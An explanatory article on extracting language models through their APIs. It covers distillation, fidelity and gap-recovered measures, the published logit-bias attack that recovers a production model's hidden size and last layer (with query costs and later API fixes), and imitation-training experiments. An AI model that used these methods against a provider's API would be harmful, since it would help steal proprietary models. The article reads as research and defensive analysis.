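# How much of a frontier language model can be extracted through its API, and what partial copies are good for

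## What counts as copying a model, in full or in part

Model extraction is the practice of using one machine-learning model's answers to build or improve another. It mainly concerns the large language models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell as a service. A customer sends text over the internet and gets back an answer from a model running on the company's servers. The customer never receives the model itself, but can train a different model on its answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that some AI developers already face allegations of having built commercial models this way. How much an extractor gets depends a good deal on what one means by a copy.

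### How companies make and sell a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and knows the network's design can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which partly explains why many companies keep their weights private and why others look for a cheaper way to get a model. Some developers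 publish their weights, and an extractor with no model of its own can download one of these open-weight models and train it further.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The model learns most of its general knowledge of language, facts and code at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

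Much of that extra computation goes into a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Customers pay for the trace but mostly cannot read it. In a sample response from OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the API withholds. The customer sees the other 162 and can request a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in which a different model writes the summary and no setting returns the raw trace.

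The interface through which all this passes is the API (application programming interface). When an extractor trains on what comes out of it, the method is usually distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Distillation is a standard technique, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into cheaper small ones. Zhao and colleagues write the unauthorised version down formally. The extractor sends N prompts, within some budget, to a teacher M, stores each prompt $x_i$ with its answer $M(x_i)$, and then looks for the student that differs least from the teacher on the stored pairs:

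$$M' = \arg\min_{m \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(m(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here H is the set of models the extractor can train, and L is a penalty for each difference. The sum runs only over the prompts the extractor sent. The student's output on any other prompt depends on how well the training generalises and on what the student had already learned.

### The weights, the behaviour, or the score

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls recovering the teacher's exact weights a strawman goal, because for many networks no number of queries can achieve it. For example, in a common type of unit, doubling all the incoming weights and halving all the outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves them unchanged. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore at best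 find one of many networks that behave identically. That would still be a serious theft, but Zhao and colleagues judge even the complete recovery of the parameters impractical for models with billions of weights.

A less literal kind of copy is the full functional copy, a student whose answers are equivalent to the teacher's, whatever its weights. Jagielski and colleagues define the strict version as identical output on every possible input. They construct a family of small networks that return zero except in one tiny region of the input space, and an extractor may have to search the whole space to find it. With inputs that take 256 values each, as pixels in ordinary images do, a network only thirty units wide can require on the order of 10<sup>24</sup> queries. A language model that changed its behaviour on a secret passphrase would pose much the same problem. Jagielski and colleagues also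 prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who holds both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

These are constructed worst cases, and they do not prove that a real language model is as hard to copy. But the number of possible inputs is still a problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> different ten-token prompts. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber any feasible set of queries. For language models, it makes more sense to use a softer standard that requires equivalent answers on practically all inputs. Answers can be equivalent even if they are worded differently, since the same model often words its answer differently the second time. Even under this standard, anyone who claims a full copy has tested it only on a sample of inputs.

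Many extractors would settle for much less. They already have a model that is weak at something, such as writing code or solving chemistry problems, and they want it to score higher. Jagielski and colleagues rank this as the easiest goal in their scheme, because the student does not have to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Such a gain is a partial capability with no fixed endpoint, so an extractor can stop whenever the student is good enough.

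### Agreeing with the teacher and being right

A student model's accuracy, or score, is how often it is right. Its fidelity measures how closely it copies the teacher's behaviour, by counting how often the two give the same answer, mistakes included. Suppose a teacher answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. A student that repeats all 100 answers has perfect fidelity and scores 75. Another student might also score 75 but get a different 25 questions wrong, and so agree with the teacher on only 50. The two students are equally good for a customer who needs a model that is right three times in four.

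Perfect fidelity is hard to reach even under very favourable conditions. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier on small pictures of clothing, then trained copies of it on the same pictures, using the original's answers as labels. The copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test pictures. When the experimenters also fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training data, leaving only tiny hardware irregularities as a source of difference, agreement rose only to 93.7%. On images of random noise, it was around 60%. The models classified about 90% of the test pictures correctly, so the copies performed the task well and differed from the original mostly on inputs unlike their training data.

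Higher fidelity to the teacher can make a student less accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design. With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. With more data, it agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's level, since a student that matches its teacher exactly cannot outperform it. With a stronger teacher, made by averaging three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. Extraction from a frontier model looks more like this last case. The teacher is much better than the student, so closer imitation mostly improves the student, at least until it nears the teacher's level.

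The evidence from language models is less clear. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled larger models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and compared each student's score with how often its final answers matched the teacher's. Students that agreed more with their teacher did not score reliably better on any of the six sets of mathematics problems, and they scored worse on two. This may be partly because the comparison mixes students of different sizes, and the larger students tended both to score higher and to agree less. Even so, low agreement does not show that the extractor got nothing.

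It is also possible to mistake an independent model for a copy. Stanton and colleagues point out that two models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if the models are unrelated, because both are often right. High agreement between two good models is therefore weak evidence of copying, and shared mistakes are stronger evidence.

Some extractors need fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the teacher even in its mistakes. For example, someone who searches a private copy for inputs that fool it, to prepare an attack on the teacher, needs the copy to have the same weaknesses. An extractor who wants a better coding model would rather not copy those weaknesses.

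### Measuring a partial gain

A raw score does not show how far extraction has brought a student. Sixty-one points might be nearly all that the teacher had to give or hardly any of it. A useful measure is the gap recovered, the share of the distance between student and teacher that training closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before training}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before training}}$$

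The measure is adapted from "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one, as humans may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. The original scale runs from the weak supervisor's score (0%) to the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers (100%). When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of language tasks. In extraction, the teacher is the stronger model, so its score becomes the top of the scale and the untrained student's score the bottom. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would therefore get 100% here, although it would get 0% in the original experiment.

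In an invented example, a student model scores 40 on a coding test and its teacher scores 75. After training on the teacher's answers, the student scores 61. It has recovered 21 points of the 35-point gap, or 60%.

The share of the gap recovered applies to only one test, and a student can recover most of the gap in coding and none in chemistry. It is also unstable when student and teacher start with similar scores. If the gap is 5 points, a chance difference of one point changes the share by 20 percentage points. The last points on a test are often harder to gain than the first, so recovering 60% of the gap doesn't necessarily take 60% of the work.

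A bigger problem is that the formula attributes the whole improvement to the teacher. The extractor in the example presumably had other options, such as buying human-written solutions, running RL on problems with known answers, or distilling from an open-weight model that anyone may use. If these would have brought the student to 54 for the same effort, the counterfactual gain, meaning the part that depended on this particular teacher, is 61 minus 54, or 7 points. That is 20% of the 35-point gap, a third of the headline figure.

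Jagielski and colleagues made this kind of comparison with image classifiers. Their teacher had learned from a billion images that the extractor could not see. The extractor had a tenth of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They measured how often the right label appeared among a model's top five guesses.

| How the student was trained | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public labels only | 83.5% |
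| Teacher's labels | 84.8% |
| Public labels, plus extra training on unlabelled photographs | 85.1% |
| Teacher's labels, plus extra training on unlabelled photographs | 86.2% |

The teacher helped, but a better training recipe without the teacher helped slightly more. When all of ImageNet was available, the advantage of the teacher's labels shrank from 1.3 points to 0.6. This baseline is demanding because it assumes the extractor already has correct labels. An extractor would gain more from the teacher in a field where good answers are scarce or expensive.

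A second experiment in the same work shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Using only 250 answers from a teacher, along with unlabelled pictures, a student learned to read digits in photographs of house numbers with 95.8% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 97.4%. This is a very large share of the gap, but anyone could label 250 photographs of digits by hand in an afternoon, so the counterfactual gain is probably close to zero.

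For language models, Ramesh and colleagues compared distilled students with students that had only ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics, distillation improved the smallest model in one family, with 0.5 billion weights, by 10.4%, and the 7-billion-weight model by 0.2%. These numbers are not a reliable guide to frontier models, because the teachers were small and two of the three distillation methods used the teacher's token probabilities, which contain more information than the text of an answer. Still, it is plausible that a teacher of modest size adds less to a student that can already do more.

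Measuring counterfactual gain requires training a second student with the same effort but without the teacher. People rarely do this outside the laboratory, because an extractor has little reason to run the comparison and even less to publish the result. Estimates for real cases are likely to rest on judgement about what the extractor could have done instead.

A gain, even a counterfactual one, does not necessarily make a model useful. If a company will deploy a coding model only once it scores 60, the 7 points in the example are valuable because they lift the student from just below that threshold to just above it. If the threshold is 70, the student is still of no use for that job, even though it has recovered 60% of the gap. The company may also need qualities that the test doesn't measure. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student can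 match its teacher's score and still lose much of what made the teacher dependable, such as reliable estimates of when it is likely to be wrong, or steady behaviour on unusual inputs. One study that Wang cites found differences in behaviour of up to 62% between code models and their distilled versions, which accuracy tests had missed. Someone who checks every answer can tolerate such differences, but a hospital could not.

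Any case of extraction therefore raises two questions. The first is whether extraction produces a counterfactual gain for a given starting model, task and number of queries. The second is whether the student is good enough for someone to use.

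## Recovering a model's weights exactly, and why this stops early

At best, an extractor could recover the teacher's own weights. A few dozen queries are enough to do this for very simple models, but researchers have recovered only one layer of large language models.

### Solving for the weights of a small model

A logistic regression is a formula that turns a few numbers into a probability. Each input has a weight, and one further number, the bias, sets the starting level. Take an invented spam filter that looks only at the number of links ($x_1$) and the number of exclamation marks ($x_2$) in a message. It returns the probability p that the message is spam:

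$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this into a linear equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

The extractor chooses the inputs and sees p, so the only unknowns are $w_1$, $w_2$ and b, which three messages are enough to find. Suppose an empty message gets 20%, a message with one link gets 50%, and a message with one exclamation mark gets 80%. The first answer gives b = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The second gives $w_1$ + b = 0, so $w_1$ = 1.39. The third gives $w_2$ + b = 1.39, so $w_2$ = 2.77. The extractor now has the whole model and can calculate, without another query, that a message with one link and one exclamation mark would get 94%.

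A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 non-redundant queries are enough to recover it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained such models on public data sets and then extracted them. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

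Neural networks are harder to extract because their equations are not linear. The extractor has to search for weights that fit the answers, and the search can settle on a wrong solution. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown weights. After 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data. If an API returned the predicted class without probabilities, extraction could take up to 100 times as many queries.

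Later researchers extracted somewhat deeper networks, but their methods do not carry over to language models. Some of these methods change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, but a language model's input consists of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts. Language models are also much larger, contain components that the methods cannot handle, and return their outputs with limited precision.

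### The last layer of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, listed these obstacles and started from the other end of the network. In a language model, everything before the last layer turns the prompt p into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, g(p). Its length h, the hidden size, is typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is the list of logits:

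$$z = W\,g(p)$$

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so the list of logits is much longer than the vector it comes from. The attack exploits this difference in length.

In a tiny model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2, each response consists of five logits computed from only two numbers. Every response is therefore a weighted sum of the same two columns of W. Once the extractor has two independent responses, every later one is a combination of them, so the stacked responses form a matrix of rank 2, however many there are.

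In a real model the rank stops growing at h. The extractor sends more than h random prompts, stacks the responses and counts the independent directions. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which orders the directions by size. The sizes drop sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. It was right to within one for five of six open-weight models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 dimensions.

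The same decomposition also yields the last layer, though in the form WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The logits cannot settle what G is, because

$$W\,g(p) = (WG)\,(G^{-1}g(p))$$

Here too, two changes cancel out and the answers stay the same. The extractor therefore knows the layer only up to a change of basis, which means the numbers are right but in a different coordinate system from the one the rest of the model uses.

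No production API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which is useful for blocking or favouring certain words. This was enough. The extractor adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five next to the token R that was already the likeliest. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

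$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query reveals four logits relative to R, so getting all the logits for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries with a vocabulary of 100,000. Finding only the hidden size, h, takes fewer queries because slightly more than h logits per prompt are enough.

OpenAI allowed tests on five of its models and confirmed that the sizes were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
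|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After this disclosure, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One fix was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much.

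A second group found the same weakness at the same time. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 responses from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the collapse between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses can only raise the count. Models of that width tend to have about 7 billion weights in use at a time. OpenAI asked the other group not to publish the real number, so the guess is unconfirmed. Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in how customers could use the method than in theft. Each model's responses occupy their own subspace, so a customer could notice when a provider quietly swaps one model for another.

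These attacks are now mostly obsolete. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still returned log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Outsiders can still estimate a model's size by other methods. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) infers the number of weights from text alone, based on how many facts a model gets right. For four versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2, each with a trillion weights, its estimates ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion.

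### What one layer is worth

The last layer of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, has 1.05 billion weights (8,192 × 128,256), or 1.5% of the total. The share is over a third in the 70-million-weight version of Pythia and shrinks as models grow. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the size of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as 1.6 trillion weights. A last layer as big as Llama's would be less than 0.1% of that.

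Even a larger share would not help much, because the last layer only converts a finished hidden vector into scores for tokens. The earlier layers process the prompt, recall facts and solve the problem. An extractor who has only W has no hidden vectors to multiply it by. They could attach W to their own network, but they would have to train that network to produce suitable hidden vectors, and the extracted layer would not make it any better at chemistry. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

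Attempts to work backwards from the recovered last layer have so far gone badly. One approach tries to determine the last layer more precisely, though even a more precise copy of it would be of little use. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and all the logits lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would reduce the unknown G to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with a million weights and a hidden size of 64. The number of responses needed grows with the square of the hidden size, and their total price grows even faster. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B at GPT-4 Turbo prices. By a crude extrapolation, the computation for a typical model of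 that size would then take thousands of years.

The layer below is harder to recover. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy network whose inputs used only 8 of 64 available directions. In one of its weight matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom could change without measurably altering any output, so no algorithm could recover them from the outputs. The toy network may exaggerate the problem, since a real model presumably uses more of its directions. The result matters only to someone who wants the weights themselves and not just the model's behaviour.

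It may still be possible to reconstruct a model's behaviour mathematically without recovering its weights. One line of work extends the rank argument from single tokens to whole passages, using a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each possible continuation, and logits in the cells. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found that such tables have approximately low rank, which means that a model's logits for one prompt are nearly a combination of its logits for others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, then proved that if the approximation is good enough, an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of the model's whole output distribution from logit queries. "Efficient" here means that the number of queries grows as a fixed power of the quantities involved, so it could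 still be huge.

This result deserves to be taken seriously, but it is far from a practical attack. The proof requires the approximation error to fall steeply as the rank rises. In a model with a billion weights, the measured error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a story-writing model with 8 million weights. The copy produced mostly readable sentences, though one described a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The algorithm also needs the full logits, which current APIs do not normally provide.

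Matching a model's scores may also be a poor way to get its skills. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The fine-tuned model then served as the teacher and the original as the student. The student recovered 12% of the gap in accuracy when it learned from the teacher's highest few scores at each position in the prompts. It recovered 56% when it learned from all the scores, although this training closed 99% of the distance between the two models' predictions, as measured by KL divergence. When it trained on solutions the teacher had written, it recovered 96%.

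The likely reason is that the scores covered only the prompts, while the written solutions contained the working. Scores for every token of a solution would presumably have taught at least as much as the text. The setting also favors the extractor, who starts from the same model that the teacher came from. Still, the text was by far the most useful of the three, and it is what nearly every API provides. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that most language-model APIs now return text and no full list of probabilities.

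### A rough information count

This is the author's own order-of-magnitude estimate of how much text alone could reveal about the weights. It compares a model of a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, with 100 billion sampled tokens, a round figure for a very large extraction campaign.

At eight bits per weight, a reasonable assumption for a current model, the weights take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, uses 4 bits for its "expert" weights, which it activates selectively, and mostly 8 for the others, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

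A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(128,256), or about 17 bits. It carries that much only if every token is equally likely, which would make the text gibberish. Real text is far more predictable, especially to an extractor who already has a decent language model. If that model can narrow the next token down to two equally likely candidates on average, seeing the token provides one bit.

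| | Bits | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 8 trillion | 100% |
| 100 billion tokens at the ceiling of 17 bits | 1.7 trillion | 21% |
| 100 billion tokens at 1 bit | 0.1 trillion | 1.25% |

The figure of one bit is an assumption, and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures something similar from the teacher's side, the effective number of plausible next tokens, called the "branching factor". *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that in Llama 3 70B this number shrinks as an answer gets longer, so long answers may provide less information per token than short ones. Part of the one bit is also chance, because when the teacher gives two tokens equal probability, a random draw decides between them, and the result contains no information about the weights.

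So 100 billion tokens cannot determine an arbitrary set of a trillion 8-bit weights. That would take about 470 billion tokens even at the ceiling of about 17 bits per token, and 8 trillion at one bit per token. These limits apply only to text output. The full logits for a single position in a model as wide as Llama 3 70B depend on 8,192 hidden numbers, which at 16 bits each total about 131,000 bits, thousands of times what a sampled token can carry.

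A full functional copy may still be possible despite this count, because reproducing the model's behaviour may take far fewer bits than the weights occupy. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which can only be memorized, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8. For a trillion weights, this means 3.6 trillion or 0.8 trillion bits, and the lower figure is below the 1.7 trillion that 100 billion tokens could carry at most. At one bit per token, the extractor would still be short by a factor of 8 to 36. Both estimates come from much smaller models, and storing random data is not the same as having a skill, so neither settles how compactly one could describe a frontier model's behaviour.

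Even with enough bits, an extractor could fail, because it also has to find a model that fits them. Golowich and colleagues point out that some very simple low-rank models are probably infeasible to learn from sampled text alone, however much of it there is.

The count is also too pessimistic for most extractors, because it treats everything in the teacher as unknown. An extractor with a capable open-weight model already has the grammar, the common facts and much of the programming knowledge, and needs only the missing part, which could be small for a single skill. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction, so estimates of how small that part is have to come from training students and measuring what they gain.

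## Training on final answers: narrow skills transfer before broad ones

Most APIs return only text, so an extractor usually trains a model to imitate that text. A few thousand examples can be enough to transfer much of a single skill. When researchers tried in 2023 to copy a chatbot's whole range of abilities this way, their models mostly learned its style.

### How imitation works

Imitation starts with writing the queries. This step needs the most thought, because the student learns only from what the extractor asked. An extractor may already have suitable questions, such as a company's old support tickets, or may get a language model to invent them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, started with ten trivia questions and their answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of these pairs at random and asked it to write similar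 questions and answers, until they had 6,000 pairs.

Some correct answers are useless to an extractor. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) collected 1,500 medical topics on which training did not measurably improve the student model. They include obsolete topics such as humoral pathology, the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. An extractor can try to save queries by asking about topics where the student's predictions are least certain, but this can waste queries on topics like humoral pathology, where its predictions are also uncertain.

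The extractor then filters the answers. Gudibande and colleagues took about 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English conversations. If the answers are code, the extractor can also run them and drop the ones that fail.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y of T tokens, the training reduces this penalty:

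$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the token the teacher wrote at position t, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The penalty is 1.39 if the student gave that token a probability of 25%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. The penalty leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the student learns only to answer questions.

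### Whether this counts as distillation

In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described knowledge distillation as a way for a student to match its teacher's whole probability distribution. For a language model, this means using the probability q that the teacher gives to every token v in the vocabulary V:

$$L_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

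Suppose that after "The meeting is", the teacher assigns a probability of 60% to "on", 30% to "at" and 10% to "next". This loss trains the student on all three probabilities, whereas someone who uses a text API gets only the word that the teacher sampled.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, argued in June 2026 that distillation through an API is impossible because closed APIs do not offer the full probabilities. This is true only if distillation means training on those probabilities. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, the researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that this technical form does not work through an API. But he notes that people now use the word for any training on a stronger model's outputs, which he would rather call synthetic data. Nobody disputes that an extractor can train on outputs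 obtained through an API.

The two losses also have the same target. If the teacher samples its words from q, the SFT loss averaged over many answers equals the distillation loss. For example, if the teacher gives "on" a 60% probability after "The meeting is", about 600 of a thousand sampled continuations will start with "on", and a student trained on all of them will end up close to 60%. Sampled text is a noisier signal than the probabilities themselves, so the student may need more examples. An API can also distort the signal by raising the probability of likely words before sampling.

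### Early success with single skills

The first good evidence on language models came from experiments on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a passage into lists of numbers rather than a chat reply, and companies fine-tuned it for tasks such as telling whether a review is positive. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on four public data sets to make teacher models. The student models started from the same public BERT but saw none of the teachers' training examples.

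The training queries were also nonsensical. Some were strings of random words, such as one beginning "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", which the teacher rated 76.5% negative. Others used text from Wikipedia, but the questions about it were still jumbled.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Teacher's score | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
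| Positive or negative sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed to train | 66.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, where the measure gives partial credit for overlapping words. The last row looks better than it is, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1. The student closed about a third of the gap between that baseline and the original model's score. With 50 times as many queries, at a cost of about $516, it scored 72.7 and closed about three quarters of the gap.

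For three of the tasks, Krishna and colleagues also tested returning only the teacher's choice, without its probabilities. This lowered the students' scores by 0.1 to 0.8 points. These tasks have only two or three possible answers, so withholding the probabilities hid less information than it would with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Even so, the result suggests that withholding probabilities is a weak defense against extraction.

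The student's own pretraining mattered much more. A student pretrained on English can apparently learn a task even from gibberish like the Wikipedia queries. On the passage task, a small network that started from random weights scored only 54.0 after training on those queries, compared with BERT's 86.1. The small network reached 70.3 when it trained on the same teacher's answers to real questions, so it could learn more of the task. XLNet, a stronger pretrained model than BERT, scored 89.2 after training on the Wikipedia queries, even though the answers came from a BERT teacher.

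All four data sets were public, so an extractor could have downloaded them and trained a better model. The experiment stands in for the case where a company's training examples are private. It also tests only students that each do one task and answer in a fixed form.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

By early 2023 several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. For broad imitation, they combined the ShareGPT conversations with about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public Discord servers. All of this data was already on the web, so they sent no queries to the API. They varied the training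 data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the students got more training data.

The broad students scored no higher than before imitation training, and sometimes lower, on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (programming) and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). Larger starting models scored better on all three, so the choice of student mattered more than the amount of imitation data.

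The raters had mostly been judging style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%. When ChatGPT answers a prompt with a list and is given the same prompt again, it writes a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 98% of the student's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57%. Asked about two reinforcement-learning algorithms, the best student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but Gudibande and colleagues found the answer completely wrong. The crowd workers were unlikely to notice errors like this without expert knowledge or a lot of time. They saw no coding prompts, because they could not have judged the answers reliably.

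The students learned some useful behaviour along with the style. They followed instructions much better than the original models, and they became less toxic because they also learned to decline certain requests, as ChatGPT does.

Imitation of a single task went much better. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the LLaMA students got these scores:

| Training data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
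|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the trivia questions closed 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. The broad collection was far bigger, but training on it made both students worse.

Format probably explains some of this difference. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match, and a student that has learned to chat may put the right name in the middle of a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks in this way. Format could also explain part of the improvement, since the 6,000 examples showed the student what kind of short answer to give. It is also unclear how much the extraction gained over using the public training set for Natural Questions instead.

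The contrast is still encouraging for an extractor who wants only a partial capability. Broad imitation spreads the queries over everything people ask a chatbot, so each topic gets only a few examples. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak starting model would take a data set close to the size used in pretraining, roughly a thousand times larger than a typical imitation set. Someone who only wants a model that answers trivia or writes database queries can use every query for that skill and stop when the model works. They could then add other skills the same way and have a useful product that is still very far from a full copy.

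Training on final answers works best for skills with a repeated pattern. It works less well for facts, because learning the length of one river doesn't help a model give the length of another.

### What has changed since 2023

Human ratings can still mislead, so anyone who claims to have copied a frontier model should show results on tests where the student can't score well by sounding confident.

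The finding that the starting model matters most has also held up, but extractors can now start from much better open-weight models. LLaMA 13B was far behind ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to be weak across such a large gap. They also wrote that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the other's behaviour. Extractors are now closer to this second case, but a strong starting model also gives them less reason to extract. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that the best open-weight models may now be good enough teachers to make the closed APIs unnecessary, and are perhaps easier to work with.

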